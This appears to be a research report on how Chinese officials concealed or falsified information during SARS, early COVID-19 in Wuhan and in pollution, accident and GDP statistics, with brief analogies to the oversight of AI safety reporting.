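Jiang put his name and telephone number at the top of the letter, which let reporters and the WHO check his claims. TIME later recounted that the WHO raised the claims with Chinese leaders and that other doctors confirmed them anonymously. The magazine credits him with forcing the government to deal honestly with the disease, though it had an interest in making its own story seem important. Fewsmith cites a report by John Pomfret of The Washington Post that on April 7 Wen was already talking about the army's failure to report. If so, the premier probably learned little from the letter, which would mainly have made the official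 figures impossible to defend in public.

Some officials kept hiding patients after it appeared. Doctors told The Washington Post that authorities, on the Beijing city government's orders, had moved more than 70 SARS patients out of hospitals so that visiting WHO teams would not find them. ChinaFile describes patients being driven around the city in taxis and buses during the visits. On April 16, WHO investigators said publicly that the international community did not trust the city's figures. The city had admitted to 37 cases, while one WHO expert estimated 100 to 200, which also turned out to be too low.

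### The order of April 17

On April 17 the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party, warned officials against covering up cases and demanded accurate and timely reports. The ministry told every province to report each day's cases by noon the next day, and Party and government leaders were made responsible for SARS in their own areas. Lower levels had not responded seriously to the State Council's April 2 meeting, but the whole system mobilized after April 17. Huang's explanation is that the State Council leads the government, while the Standing Committee can make clear what the Party wants.

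On April 20 the government raised Beijing's count from 37 confirmed cases to 339, with another 402 suspected. The same day it removed Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong. The decision to remove them seems to have been made late, since the official news agency had named both men deputy heads of a new SARS task force two days earlier. Vice Premier Wu Yi took over the health ministry, and Wang Qishan, a politician with strong connections, replaced Meng. Fewsmith thinks the leadership chose them because they had enough personal influence to make stubborn local bureaucracies cooperate. A week later Beijing had more than 1,100 confirmed cases. The increase presumably included both new infections and cases that had been concealed earlier, but the totals alone don't show how many there were of each.

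The State Council sent inspection teams to 26 provinces to search government records for unreported cases and to fire officials who had been lax about prevention. By May 8 the government had fired or penalized more than 120 officials, and Huang cites an estimate of nearly 1,000 disciplined by the end of May. The method was not new, since Fewsmith notes that the authorities had disciplined more than 60 officials in a single province during the 1998 floods. But hiding a case had become riskier since March because inspectors from Beijing were now checking the records.

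The leadership's message soon became mixed. On April 28 the full Politburo called for a balance between fighting SARS and economic growth, and Huang feared that local officials would use this as a reason to do less. The campaign still continued, and 18,000 people were in quarantine in Beijing by May 7. The epidemic weakened in late May, the WHO lifted its advice against travel to Beijing on June 24, and the last two patients left hospital on August 16.

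### A new reason to lie

The order of April 17 punished concealment, but it also made officials personally liable for the number of cases in their area. Many had to sign a "responsibility pledge", which often took no account of how good the local hospitals were. Huang warned that this made deception more likely, since an official worried about his post when an outbreak is imminent "may well choose to lie". The inspectors made hiding a case riskier, but the pledge gave officials more to lose by reporting one, and it would remain after the inspectors left.

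Huang writes that officials were still manipulating SARS figures after April 17. He points to a pattern in which reported cases fell after upper-level leaders demanded fewer. This is suggestive but weak proof of falsification, because leaders made these demands during a campaign of mass quarantine, which should itself have reduced cases, and the epidemic did end. Some officials also overreacted, because they found it safer to look overzealous than soft. Until June 2, for example, Shanghai quarantined people from hard-hit regions for ten days even if they had no symptoms.

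The reforms that followed aimed mainly to get information to the central government. In May the State Council issued rules requiring truthful reports on health emergencies, and the government began building an online network so that hospitals could report cases to it directly. The public gained no matching right to know. *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak*, also from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, describes how police arrested a Beijing resident for sending messages about an undiagnosed contagious disease in the city. People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, reported his arrest on April 23, three days after the government admitted to 339 cases. In June the authorities blocked an issue of the magazine Caijing that discussed how the government had handled SARS.

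Jiang escaped punishment at first. The authorities detained him later, after he wrote another letter, this one urging the government to admit wrongdoing in the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Susan Jakes, the reporter who broke his SARS story, suggested in an article excerpted by China Digital Times that his SARS disclosures may have contributed to his rough treatment, because they brought down two protégés of the former president, Jiang Zemin. Fewsmith disagrees about one of the two, the mayor, whom he describes as loyal to Hu Jintao, the new Party leader.

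## Why did the reporting system built after SARS fail in Wuhan?

The direct reporting system, an online network that China began building after SARS, opened on January 1, 2004. Disease figures had previously gone up once a month, level by level. Now national health officials could see a case as soon as a hospital entered it. A former deputy director of the Chinese CDC, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*, put the system's cost at 730 million yuan. By the mid-2010s it reached 97% of hospitals and 89% of township clinics, according to *Public Health Crises In Comparison* (2021). Software searched the data every day for unusual clusters and sent warnings by text message. The software caught all 30 dengue outbreaks between 2009 and 2012.

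The system had a special plan for pneumonia of unknown cause, as Echowall notes, and officials had practiced for such an emergency. *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (Yang 2026) describes a national exercise in July 2019 that rehearsed the arrival of a new coronavirus. Hubei, Wuhan's province, held its own drills for MERS, a disease related to SARS, before the city hosted the World Military Games that autumn. Gao Fu, the head of the Chinese CDC, had said that spring that he was "very confident" nothing like SARS would happen again.

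A new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, but the city's hospitals did not enter their first cases into the system. Gao learned of the outbreak from group chats on his phone.

### One reform for information, another for authority

Lv and colleagues trace the failure to a second reform. The Emergency Response Law of 2007 moved control of outbreaks from health officials, who had struggled to get cooperation during SARS, to local governments, which command every department in their area. The law sorts emergencies into four levels. The State Council takes over at Level I, the most serious. At the other three, the local government runs disease surveillance, issues public warnings and decides which level the emergency has reached. The National Health Commission, which now does the old health ministry's job, can only advise.

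In theory, the two reforms fit together. A city would contain a small outbreak while Beijing watched the figures and would step in if they rose. But Beijing could see only the cases that someone entered in the system. Doctors had no access to it. They reported cases to their hospital's public health department, which entered them, and the hospital had to obey local leaders. The Chinese CDC ran the system but had no authority over hospitals or even its own local branches.

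The rules also left a gap, as Lv and colleagues point out. The infectious disease law punished anyone who concealed or delayed a report, but no law punished a hospital for reporting outside the system. A 2015 standard required hospitals to enter unknown infectious diseases in the system within two hours, but it was not legally binding. A hospital that telephoned its local CDC branch could fairly say that it had reported.

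The direct reporting system was meant to run parallel to the ordinary reporting chain. But the people who entered reports answered to the city, so leaders who could stop a report in the ordinary chain could also stop one in the direct system.

### From the first phone calls to a count of zero

Doctors in Wuhan did report the outbreak. On December 29, Zhang Jixian, a physician at a Wuhan hospital, reported seven cases of an unusual pneumonia, and the province later gave her an award. Other doctors told their hospitals' public health departments, which reported the cases to local CDC branches by telephone.

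On December 30 the city's health commission sent an urgent notice ordering every clinic and hospital to search the past week's admissions for pneumonia of unknown cause and email it the results by four o'clock that afternoon. The survey must have given the city a far better picture of the outbreak than Beijing had.

Gao learned of the commission's notices from his group chats that evening. Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, recounts in Good Authority's *China’s early warning system didn’t work on covid-19. Here’s the story* (2020) that Gao telephoned the head of the Wuhan CDC and learned that the number of cases was already well above the reporting threshold. Gao alerted the National Health Commission, which sent a team of experts the next day. Beijing therefore heard of the outbreak quickly, but by luck.

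On December 31 the city told the public about 27 cases, seven of them critical. A later Chinese CDC study counted 104 cases in December, 15 of them fatal. Doctors could not have recognized every case at the time, which explains some of the difference.

In early January the city tightened its control of case reporting. Hospitals could enter a confirmed case only after the city's health commission and then the province's had approved it. Staff at Wuhan Central Hospital recalled that instructions to report cautiously turned into "trying not to report at all".

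The city's commission also narrowed the definition of a case. It changed the national experts' protocol to require that a patient had been exposed to the Huanan seafood market, as many of the first patients had. This excluded Zhang's first three patients, members of one family that had never been there. According to the Associated Press' *China didn’t warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days*, a patient also needed a positive test, and the sample then had to go to Beijing for sequencing.

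This definition hid the fact that people were catching the disease from each other. The city closed the market on January 1. If animals there had been the only source, new cases should soon have stopped. Hospitals kept admitting patients with the same symptoms, but most did not count as cases because they had no link to the market.

Wuhan reported no new confirmed cases from January 5 to January 17, while hundreds of patients were appearing in hospitals in the city and elsewhere. *Public Health Crises In Comparison* dates the gap from January 11 to 18, but internal Chinese CDC bulletins obtained by the Associated Press support the longer period. The city's legislature and its advisory body held their annual meetings from January 6 to 10, and their provincial counterparts met in Wuhan from January 11 to 17. Fortune (2020) reported that on January 17, researchers at Imperial College London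 used the number of travelers passing through Wuhan's airport to estimate that the city had about 1,723 cases, when the official total was 41.

The timing of the meetings is circumstantial evidence of a motive, much as it was in Beijing in 2003. Yang doubts that anyone needed an explicit order. In an interview in Peaple's *Dali Yang* (2024), he said that local media always want bad news to disappear at that time of year and the city was nearly euphoric after the Military Games.

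Local leaders also had a financial interest in the Spring Festival holiday and a public image to protect. Wuhan gave away tickets to tourist attractions. On January 18, the residential community of Baibuting held its annual New Year banquet for tens of thousands of people, three days after the director of the National Health Commission had reportedly suggested limits on mass gatherings. Baibuting had held a national award as a model community since 2001, and Lv and colleagues describe its banquet as a showcase for social stability.

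Lv and colleagues also consider whether local officials were protecting the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which some people suspect the virus escaped from. They think this is unlikely because the institute belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which answers to the central government, so the city had no reason or authority to cover up for it. Officials who knew of a leak would also have had little reason to close the market or make a link to it part of the diagnosis. This argument is about what local officials believed and doesn't establish where the virus came from.

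### Punishing the doctors who talked

On December 30 Li Wenliang, a doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told others about cases that resembled SARS. Early the next morning the city's health commission and his hospital reprimanded him for spreading false rumors. Police later made him sign a promise not to do it again. On January 2 national television announced that eight doctors had been punished for "rumor-mongering". Yang told the Associated Press that this amounted to "intimidation of an entire profession".

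Li was close to the truth, because the virus is a relative of the one that causes SARS. An international panel later named it SARS-CoV-2 over the Chinese government's objections. Yang writes that Li and Ai Fen, another Wuhan doctor, did not fully understand the outbreak at the time. In his view, their cases matter because they show that the authorities put stability and control of the story ahead of openness.

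Li Yunhua, a Wuhan radiologist, said that between January 6 and 20 he read scans showing likely infections among medical staff who had no contact with the market. He said his hospital was barred from reporting such infections, and he and his colleagues hesitated to speak up because they feared the police. A second team of national experts went to Wuhan on January 8 and found no clear sign that the disease was spreading between people. More than half a dozen doctors and nurses fell ill before the team left.

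Several specialists interviewed for *Public Health Crises In Comparison* believe that local health officials withheld this information from the visiting experts. One of them is Yanzhong Huang, whose account of SARS describes similar behavior. He calls the sick health workers "smoking-gun evidence" of human-to-human transmission and says the city's commission clearly knew about them. He is judging from outside, however, and cites no document that proves what the commission told the team.

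Li caught the disease, and the authorities announced his death on February 7. The news caused anger across a country where many people were already confined to their homes. Li's hospital had tried to stop its doctors from wearing masks, and the public now learned that the police had reprimanded him for a warning that might have protected them. China's Supreme People's Court criticized the punishment of the doctors, saying that the epidemic might have been easier to control if people had believed the "rumors". A doctor deciding whether to warn others in the first days of an outbreak cannot count on such support, because it comes only after events have proved the warning right.

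### How much of the blame belongs to Beijing?

Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said in late January that he could disclose information only with authorization from above. The rules partly supported his claim. After SARS, the health ministry had allowed provinces and cities to publish information about legally reportable diseases, and the new disease did not become one until January 20. But the 2007 law left public warnings to local governments in any emergency below Level I, and the city had already published a statement on December 31.

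Divided authority let local and national officials each hold the other responsible. On January 19, as the situation clearly worsened, the local authorities said they had done a good job under the leadership of the National Health Commission. The commission replied that it too had done well, but that the primary responsibility was local. Yang told Peaple that each was preparing to blame the other if things went wrong. Ran (2024), in a review of Yang's book *Wuhan*, suggests that Chinese policymakers may have chosen a fragmented system because it obscures who is at fault when a policy fails.

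Beijing also had its own information about the virus. Several laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing had genetic sequences by about the turn of the year, and national laboratories were working to identify the virus between January 1 and 3. On January 12, the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung confirmed infections in six members of one family in Shenzhen, in southern China, and said he informed CDC branches at every level, including Beijing. Officials in Wuhan could not have blocked that report, but the Chinese CDC's internal figures did not include the family, and Shenzhen recorded its first case only on January 19. The Associated Press concludes that it is uncertain whether local officials failed to report cases or national officials failed to record them.

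The evidence is better for what Beijing did from January 14. Thailand had found the first case outside China the day before. On the 14th, Ma Xiaowei, the director of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials and called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS. An internal memo on the meeting, which the Associated Press obtained from an anonymous source and confirmed with two others, warned that human-to-human transmission was possible and that every locality had to prepare for a pandemic.

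The Chinese CDC began its highest level of internal emergency response on January 15. The commission sent the provinces 63 pages of instructions, marked not for public disclosure, which told hospitals to open fever clinics and staff to wear protective gear. On January 15, Li Qun, the head of the Chinese CDC's emergency center, also told state television that the risk of sustained transmission between people was low. His statement did not strictly contradict the instructions, since a disease can pass between people without spreading far, but the public heard only his reassurance.

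Xi Jinping first commented publicly on January 20, and the epidemiologist Zhong Nanshan announced on television that the disease was contagious. According to the Associated Press, more than 3,000 people had been infected during almost a week of public silence. In the memo, Ma had stressed social stability ahead of the national political meetings in March. Daniel Mattingly, a Yale political scientist, guesses that the leaders wanted to wait and see what happened, but the documents do not include their reasons.

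Macau Daily Times reports that Xi said in February he had led the response since January 7. He presumably wanted to show that he had acted early, but by his account he was also in charge during 13 days when the public heard nothing from him. The commission published its own notice of the teleconference in February, but left out passages that showed how alarmed officials had been.

Other health experts defend Beijing. Ray Yip, who once headed the US CDC's office in China, thinks waiting until January 20 to alert the public was "not an unreasonable delay" because officials were already taking the right steps in private. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist at the University of Hong Kong, notes that a false alarm can damage the public's trust in health officials. These arguments are fair for hospitals, which used the six days to prepare, but weaker for the public, because millions of people were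 starting their holiday journeys and could have stayed at home or worn masks.

Wuhan and Hubei therefore seem to bear most of the blame until January 14, since they controlled what entered the system and had narrowed the case definition. The Shenzhen report is an important exception. After January 14, the silence was mainly Beijing's choice. As with SARS, a case abroad helped force officials to act, because no Chinese official could keep Thailand from reporting it.

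### How uncertain was the science?

Some delay would probably have occurred under any government. It was flu season, and most early patients had some connection with the market. SARS had come from animals, so specialists expected the same pattern. Yang told Peaple that some leading experts wanted a narrow definition because a wider one would have required too many tests. Xu Jianguo, who led the first national team, may well have believed what he told a Hong Kong newspaper on January 6, that there was no evidence of transmission between people and no chance of wide spread over the holiday.

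The evidence of contagion grew steadily, however, starting with the family whose cases Zhang reported on December 29. In early January a major Wuhan hospital ran its own tests, concluded that the virus was contagious and tried to tell the authorities. Later evidence included the sick doctors and nurses and the family in Shenzhen. A cautious expert could have explained away any one of these, but hardly all of them. Because hospitals could not report freely, few people could see all the evidence together, so the concealment was partly responsible for the visiting experts' uncertainty.

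Yang's book combines the two explanations. According to another review of *Wuhan* (Cheng 2026), the book argues that officials kept to routines that favored stability, which let mistaken assumptions go unchallenged at several levels. Yang calls the result an "organizational climate of silence". On this account, the reporting system could fail without anyone knowing the whole truth and deciding to hide it. An official who hopes that an outbreak is small will find it easy to accept a definition that keeps the numbers low.

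Yang argues, in a passage that Ran quotes, that there would have been "a real and non-trivial chance" of containing the outbreak early if information had flowed freely. The Associated Press cites a paper that found that warning the public a week earlier, so that people could keep their distance, wear masks and travel less, could have cut cases by up to two-thirds.

That figure measures earlier action, so earlier reporting would have had the same effect only if the government had acted on it at once. It did not do so in 2003, and in 2020 Beijing waited six days after the teleconference. But Yang told Peaple that people would have taken precautions at the mere mention of a SARS-like virus, because they remembered 2003.

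China did move faster than it had with SARS. According to *Public Health Crises In Comparison*, national mobilization took four months from the first SARS cases, but less than one month in 2020. The paper attributes this partly to better communications, including informal channels such as Gao's group chats. But the new virus was much more infectious, so a shorter delay did far more damage.

### New laws since Wuhan

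In February 2020 Xi called the epidemic a major test of how China governs itself. He admitted that some localities had responded chaotically, even reversing orders within a day. Yang points out that Xi prescribed better laws and institutions but did not address the incentives that had made officials keep quiet. That spring the national legislature's standing committee listed 17 laws for urgent drafting or revision, including the infectious disease law and the Emergency Response Law.

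The National Health Commission published a draft revision of the infectious disease law in October 2020, but the standing committee did not pass a version until April 2025. It took effect that September, and a separate Public Health Emergency Response Law followed in November. Yang thinks the leadership was preoccupied with its "zero-COVID" policy of stamping out every outbreak and, while celebrating its success, had little wish to examine its first mistakes.

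One change in the new infectious disease law responds directly to what happened in Wuhan. When necessary, officials can now apply the strictest control measures to an outbreak of unknown cause, without waiting for the central government to add the disease to the official list.

Yang reports that both new laws prohibit concealment, delay and interference with reporting. The old law also banned concealment, but that did not prevent it in 2003 or in Wuhan. Protection for people who report is newer. The 2020 draft shielded lawful reporters from liability, and legislators debating the emergency law stressed immunity for people who report. Yang's evidence for these protections comes mainly from drafts and debates, so it does not show how far the final laws go. Immunity would lower an official's legal risk, but it could not stop a mayor from passing him over for promotion.

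New surveillance rules may do more, because they raise the chance of detection. Since the end of 2025, hospitals have had to watch for diseases of unknown cause and track visits to fever clinics, while the authorities must monitor public opinion and online sales of medicines. Local officials do not control who buys fever medicine, so an outbreak they hide should still show up in sales. However, hospitals still send abnormal signals to the local CDC first.

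The national disease control administration that Beijing set up in 2021 under the National Health Commission now leads local CDCs in their professional work, which sounds much like the weak guidance that vertical leaders gave before. Lv and colleagues had recommended giving health officials binding authority over disease reporting and linking the reporting system directly to hospitals' diagnostic records. They doubted that even this would be enough while local leaders could still issue binding orders and Beijing still judged those leaders on growth and stability.

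Yang gives a "qualified yes" to whether China would handle the next outbreak better, and expects most of the improvement in the middle and later phases. In the first days, when nobody is sure what the disease is, reporting bad news to superiors may still be risky, and Party committees still lead the response.

The public also has more ways to report outbreaks now. In November 2025 the disease control administration told provinces to build or improve hotlines, websites and social media accounts that accept tips, and in February 2026 it announced rewards for those who first report a major outbreak. These tips all go to the authorities, whereas Li Wenliang warned others directly. Yang does not describe any new protection for a doctor who does that.

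## How often do local officials falsify what they report, and what stops them?

The SARS and Wuhan cover-ups are known because the diseases spread too widely to hide, so they cannot show how often officials conceal things that never come out. Estimating that requires many routine records and a way to find out what officials knew when they wrote them. Researchers have used leaked emails, reported figures that cluster just on the passing side of a target, and the dates when machines replaced people in collecting the data.

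### A propaganda department's mailbox

In December 2014 somebody leaked the email archive of a Communist Party propaganda department in south-central China. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, call the place J. Prefecture. One of the department's jobs was to read what residents posted online and pass important complaints to the province, which could then pass them higher. The archive held 2,768 emails and 643 monitoring reports from 2012 to 2014. The department sent some reports to the province and kept others inside the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could compare what it knew with what it told its superiors.

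They concentrated on January to November 2014, when the archive is fullest. In those months the department recorded 1,412 complaints and sent 590 of them (42%) to the province. How often it did so depended on whom a complaint accused:

| Whom the complaint accused of wrongdoing | Recorded | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| A county with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
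| Any other county | 136 | 68 | 50% |

Pan and Chen counted a county as tied to the prefecture's leaders if at least two of the 14 members of the prefecture's top Party committee had been born or had worked in that county. Six of the 12 counties met this test. Roughly 43% of the remaining complaints, on subjects such as pollution, schools and taxis, were reported upward. The department was therefore quite willing to report wrongdoing in counties where the prefecture's leaders had no such ties.

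In one complaint in the archive, posts from one county accused a police station chief of leading staff who tortured suspects and left them without water for about 30 hours. The department reported this complaint to the province. It did not report another, in which posts from a different county said that about ten city management officers had beaten citizens for amusement outside a building where a provincial conference on petitions and social stability was meeting.

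Pan and Chen tested four innocent reasons a clerk might leave a complaint out of reports to the province: it was unimportant, it rested on hearsay, the province might already have heard of it from the police or the petitions office, or the prefecture should settle it alone. After controlling for measures of all four, complaints against the prefecture were still 21 percentage points less likely to be passed up than others, and complaints against connected counties were 11 points less likely to be passed up than those against unconnected counties. First-hand complaints were no more likely to be passed up than hearsay, and the most common topics were no more likely to be passed up than rare ones. Grievances shared by many people were much less likely to be passed up than individual ones, though a province worried about protests would presumably want to hear about the shared ones first.

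The finding about connected counties is the weaker of the two. It is significant only at the 10% level once the other explanations are included, a looser standard than researchers usually accept. All the evidence comes from one prefecture, and nobody can authenticate the archive, although its size and messiness make a forgery unlikely. Officials may have told the province more by telephone or in person. Pan and Chen answer that the prefecture would have had less reason to hide anything in its emails if its superiors had other sources, yet it still hid things. The complaints themselves are unproven, since the department's job was to pass them on, not to check them.

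J. Prefecture may be fairly typical. Its leaders could still hope for a more senior Party position, while the province's leaders already held positions that were senior for their rank, so the prefecture had more reason to hide problems than the province had to look for them. Pan and Chen found the same arrangement in 45 of the 54 prefectures they sampled across China. This shows that the incentive is common, but not how often officials act on it, because nobody has seen the other prefectures' internal correspondence.

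Most of the complaints the department withheld were still online. The department could delete posts only from websites the prefecture ran, which carried 16% of the complaints, and it tended to delete accusations against the prefecture there. Provincial officials could have read most of the rest. Pan and Chen infer that these officials were not searching for them, because the prefecture would be unlikely to withhold so many if the province could easily spot the omissions. Even evidence that stays public for years may not raise the chance of detection if nobody looks for it. The central government has more resources, and Pan and Chen cite research in which posts naming officials and corruption on Weibo, a social media platform, predicted later corruption charges. But the national monitoring system the central government was building when they wrote would cover only prefectures and the levels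 above them.

Leaving complaints out was also safer for the department than lying. It sent regular reports of real complaints, so it technically met its duty. An inspector can show that a number is false by finding the true one, but it is harder to prove that a clerk should have included a 591st complaint. Pan told Stanford News that "there is still someone writing a report", however good the computers become.

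### Ceilings on accidental deaths

The closest precedent for grading officials on safety is a program that China's central government began in 2004. It gave each province annual "death ceilings", which were maximum numbers of accidental deaths in several categories. Officials in a province that exceeded a ceiling would find it harder to win promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) compared the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings.

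The test relies on accidents being partly random. Suppose a province is allowed at most 100 deaths a year. Officials can make mines and roads safer, but they can't control the exact total, because a bus may still crash on December 30. Across many provinces and years, totals just above the ceiling should therefore be about as common as totals at or just below it. If 30 provinces report between 96 and 100 deaths, about 30 should report between 101 and 105. If only five do, some officials have probably falsified their totals to stay within the limit.

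Fisman and Wang found such a break at the ceiling in every category of accidental death and call it suggestive of manipulation. The break doesn't show how officials would have manipulated the figures, because a province over its limit could produce the same pattern by leaving out a few deaths, recording them under a category still under its limit, or delaying their reporting until January.

The sharp break at the limit could also have an honest explanation. Officials can watch the total rise during the year, and a province close to its limit in November may shut its most dangerous mines until the new year. That would save lives and also leave few provinces just above the limit. Such closures probably don't explain a sharp break in every category, because many deaths occur in accidents that kill several people, and one such accident can push a careful province well past its limit. They could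 explain part of it, but without an independent count of deaths, nobody can tell how much comes from closures and how much from falsification.

The program may also have saved lives. Accidental deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives, and Fisman and Wang interpret this as a sign that incentives at different levels reinforce each other. However, the decline is in reported deaths, and the incentives also gave city officials a new reason to hide accidents. Because a province's deaths in one year influenced its ceiling for the next, a province well below its limit might have reported extra deaths to get an easier target. Fisman and Wang looked for this and found no sign of it.

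Fisman told the American Economic Association that anyone designing such incentives should think like the safety inspector, who will respond partly by making things safer and partly by manipulating the measure. If Beijing capped the number of serious AI incidents allowed in each province, it should expect few provinces to report a number just above the cap.

### Blue-sky days

Air quality offers better evidence because cities report it every day. From 2000, China required 113 major cities to publish a daily air pollution index. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if its index was 100 or lower. Between 2006 and 2010, air quality was worth 20 points in the grade that each city received for its environmental work. A city earned all 20 if more than 85% of its days were blue-sky days and none if fewer than 30% were. Between those levels, each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point,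 so lowering a day's index from 101 to 100 raised the city's grade, but lowering it further did not.

For *Effortless Perfection*, Ghanem and Zhang (2013) obtained confidential daily readings from 2001 to 2010 for the three pollutants used to calculate the index. They looked for the same kind of break that Fisman and Wang found at the death ceilings. They tested the raw readings because the index formula can create jumps in the data at some values even if everyone reports honestly.

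For PM10, the fine dust that caused about 74% of the days that failed, 61 of 111 cities showed a suspicious break at the cut-off. With this many tests, about five or six cities would be flagged by chance even if all were honest. The 61 included Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing but not Shanghai. An earlier paper, *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, found a break at 100 in the published index for 37 large cities.

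Sulfur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, the other two pollutants, showed no such pattern in the same cities. Their levels seldom determined whether a day counted as blue, so changing the readings would have carried a risk with no benefit. General carelessness about data or a local habit of dishonesty would not easily explain this difference.

Ghanem and Zhang then compared pairs of cities with similar geography on days with similar weather. Suspicious reporting was more likely when visibility was high and there was little wind. With little wind to carry dust away, a city could not count on a good reading, but if the air looked clear, a false low figure would seem plausible. Officials seem to have lied most when they were least likely to be noticed, as the model of reporting and concealment predicts.

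The rules required only 12 hours of valid measurements for a daily PM10 average, compared with 18 for the two gases. A city could easily lower its average by dropping its worst hours and blaming the equipment, without falsifying any of the readings it kept.

The break at the cut-off does not prove falsification either, because some cities did cut pollution for a few days at a time by closing factories or demanding cleaner fuel. Ghanem and Zhang argue that such measures would push many days below the line but would not leave a gap immediately above it, because nobody can control a whole city's air precisely enough to hit an exact reading. This argument is stronger for air pollution than for deaths, which officials can count as the year goes on. The test also misses some fraud. If a city subtracted the same amount from every reading, all its data would shift without creating a break.

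*A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates how much a city falsified, which is hard to learn from a count of suspicious cities. It finds that Beijing manipulated between 4% and 16.8% of its reported blue-sky days, depending on the year. If the city reported 250 blue-sky days in a year, between 10 and 42 of them would have been false. Pollution on those days was presumably only slightly above the limit. Residents could still have learned from the official data whether Beijing's air was generally bad, but the data might have misled them about whether to wear a mask on a particular day.

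Local governments in democracies may also prefer not to measure pollution on days when the result would be bad. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, studied American counties, which run their own air monitors and also issue public alerts when they expect bad air. A monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on alert days. People already suspected that it had been deliberately shut down during a traffic jam in 2013. This is only one monitor, chosen because it looked suspicious.

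### Growth figures

Economic output is the statistic China's officials are best known for falsifying. It has no threshold between success and failure as clear as 100 on the pollution index, so researchers have to compare the reported figures with data that officials have less reason to change.

In *Juking the Stats?* (2016), the political scientist Jeremy Wallace compared provinces' reported GDP growth with growth in their electricity use, which normally rises with output but which newspapers and superiors watch much less closely than GDP. Reported GDP growth exceeded electricity growth by more in years when a province's leadership changed, when growth figures matter most for careers. This check is imperfect because electricity use and output are only loosely linked. A province that moves from steel to services needs less electricity for the same growth, and new leaders may favor different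 industries. Such shifts would have to happen regularly in turnover years to produce Wallace's result, which is possible but not very likely.

*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song, 2019) estimates how much local exaggeration survives in the national total. The National Bureau of Statistics knows that local figures are too high and marks them down. The correction had averaged about 5% of GDP since the mid-2000s. The paper re-estimates output using value-added tax records, among other data. Tax records are less likely to be inflated because a firm that exaggerates its sales to please a mayor has to pay tax on them. The paper concludes that local exaggeration grew after 2008 but the bureau's correction did not keep up, so official national growth was overstated by nearly two percentage points a year through 2016.

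Tax receipts are an imperfect guide to output, since collection can become stricter or laxer, and other economists may reasonably prefer a different estimate. But according to the study, Beijing seems to have misjudged how inflated local figures had become, even though it knew officials exaggerated and had an agency correcting their numbers. A correction based on how much officials exaggerated last year fails when they begin to exaggerate more. This complicates a common defense of the system, that Beijing can recognize and correct for its subordinates' exaggeration.

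### Where falsification is worst

The air data allow something close to a controlled comparison. The same cities reported some readings that affected their score and some that did not, and only the readings that affected it look false. Any numerical target gives officials a reason to misreport, but a threshold also shows them which figures to change and by how little, and small changes are hard to catch. This is an argument for grading local leaders on a scale that changes gradually with the result, rather than on whether they stay below some number of failures.

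The second condition is that the people who will be judged by the data also produce it. Cities measured their own air, provinces counted their own dead, and J. Prefecture's propaganda department answered to the prefecture leaders who decided whether its head was promoted. Pan and Chen's comparison of counties shows that who would be blamed matters more than who writes the report. The same clerks passed on half of the accusations against unconnected counties and less than a quarter of those against their own bosses.

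Scorecards can unintentionally give officials more reason to hide bad news. In the evaluation documents Pan and Chen collected from several provinces, the largest single item was "clean government", worth 30 of 350 points, three times as much as GDP growth as a separate item. It was also a veto target. A rule meant to show that Beijing takes corruption seriously therefore gave local leaders their strongest reason to keep corruption complaints from reaching their superiors. A veto target for AI safety would give them the same reason to hide safety failures.

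Ambition seems to matter too. Pan and Chen cite Kung and Chen's research on the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to a famine around 1960. That research found that provincial leaders with more to gain from promotion were more likely to falsify grain figures, and that more people died as a result.

Officials would usually learn of alarming behavior by an AI model from a written description rather than a number. The propaganda department's emails are therefore a better guide to what could go wrong than the pollution index. A company or provincial office could accurately describe nine tests and leave out the tenth.

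### Machines in place of reports

In 2012, as part of what became its "war on pollution", the central government announced a network of automatic monitors that send their readings in real time to the central government and the public. According to *E vs G Environmental Policy and Earnings Manipulation in China* (2025), this stops local authorities from reporting only the cleaner days or hours.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) measured how reported air pollution changed when Chinese cities switched to automatic monitors. The switch came on different days in different cities, which allowed 654 before-and-after comparisons. Reported PM10 rose by 35% at once and stayed higher. Connecting a new monitor does not make the air dirtier, so the jump must have come from the measuring and reporting. On this estimate, a city that had been reporting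 100 units before the change was really at about 135.

After the change, people also searched online more for face masks and air filters, and such searches predict purchases. Residents had been protecting themselves too little because the official figures were too low. Some of the 35% could reflect differences between old and new instruments, so the figure may overstate how much officials had lied. But it is much larger than the near misses that Ghanem and Zhang's test can detect, which suggests that the break at the cut-off showed only part of the problem.

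The new automated monitors succeeded where the direct reporting system failed in Wuhan because they sent bad readings without anyone's approval. The public could also see the readings, so Beijing could not easily ignore them.

Local officials can still influence a monitor's readings by reducing traffic around it, spraying water nearby or putting it in a park. There is also some evidence, though thin, that misreporting continued after monitoring was automated. IFLScience's *Chinese cities are underreporting their air pollution data new study argues* describes research in which local stations reported less PM2.5, a finer dust than PM10, than American monitoring stations in China did. The differences were too regular to be chance, though the comparison assumes that the American readings were right. The researchers still accept that the air in Chinese cities has largely improved.

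Automatic monitoring can replace officials' reports only when people have agreed on what to measure and a sensor can measure it. This is possible for dust, but corruption complaints meet neither condition. The nearest equivalent for AI would be automatic logs of what a system does, but someone would still have to read them and recognize deception.

For economic output, Beijing instead took the calculation away from provincial officials, who looked better when the figures were high. The National Bureau of Statistics now works out each province's GDP itself. Provinces can no longer set their own totals, but much of the underlying data still comes from firms and offices they can influence.

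### A stricter law and published cases

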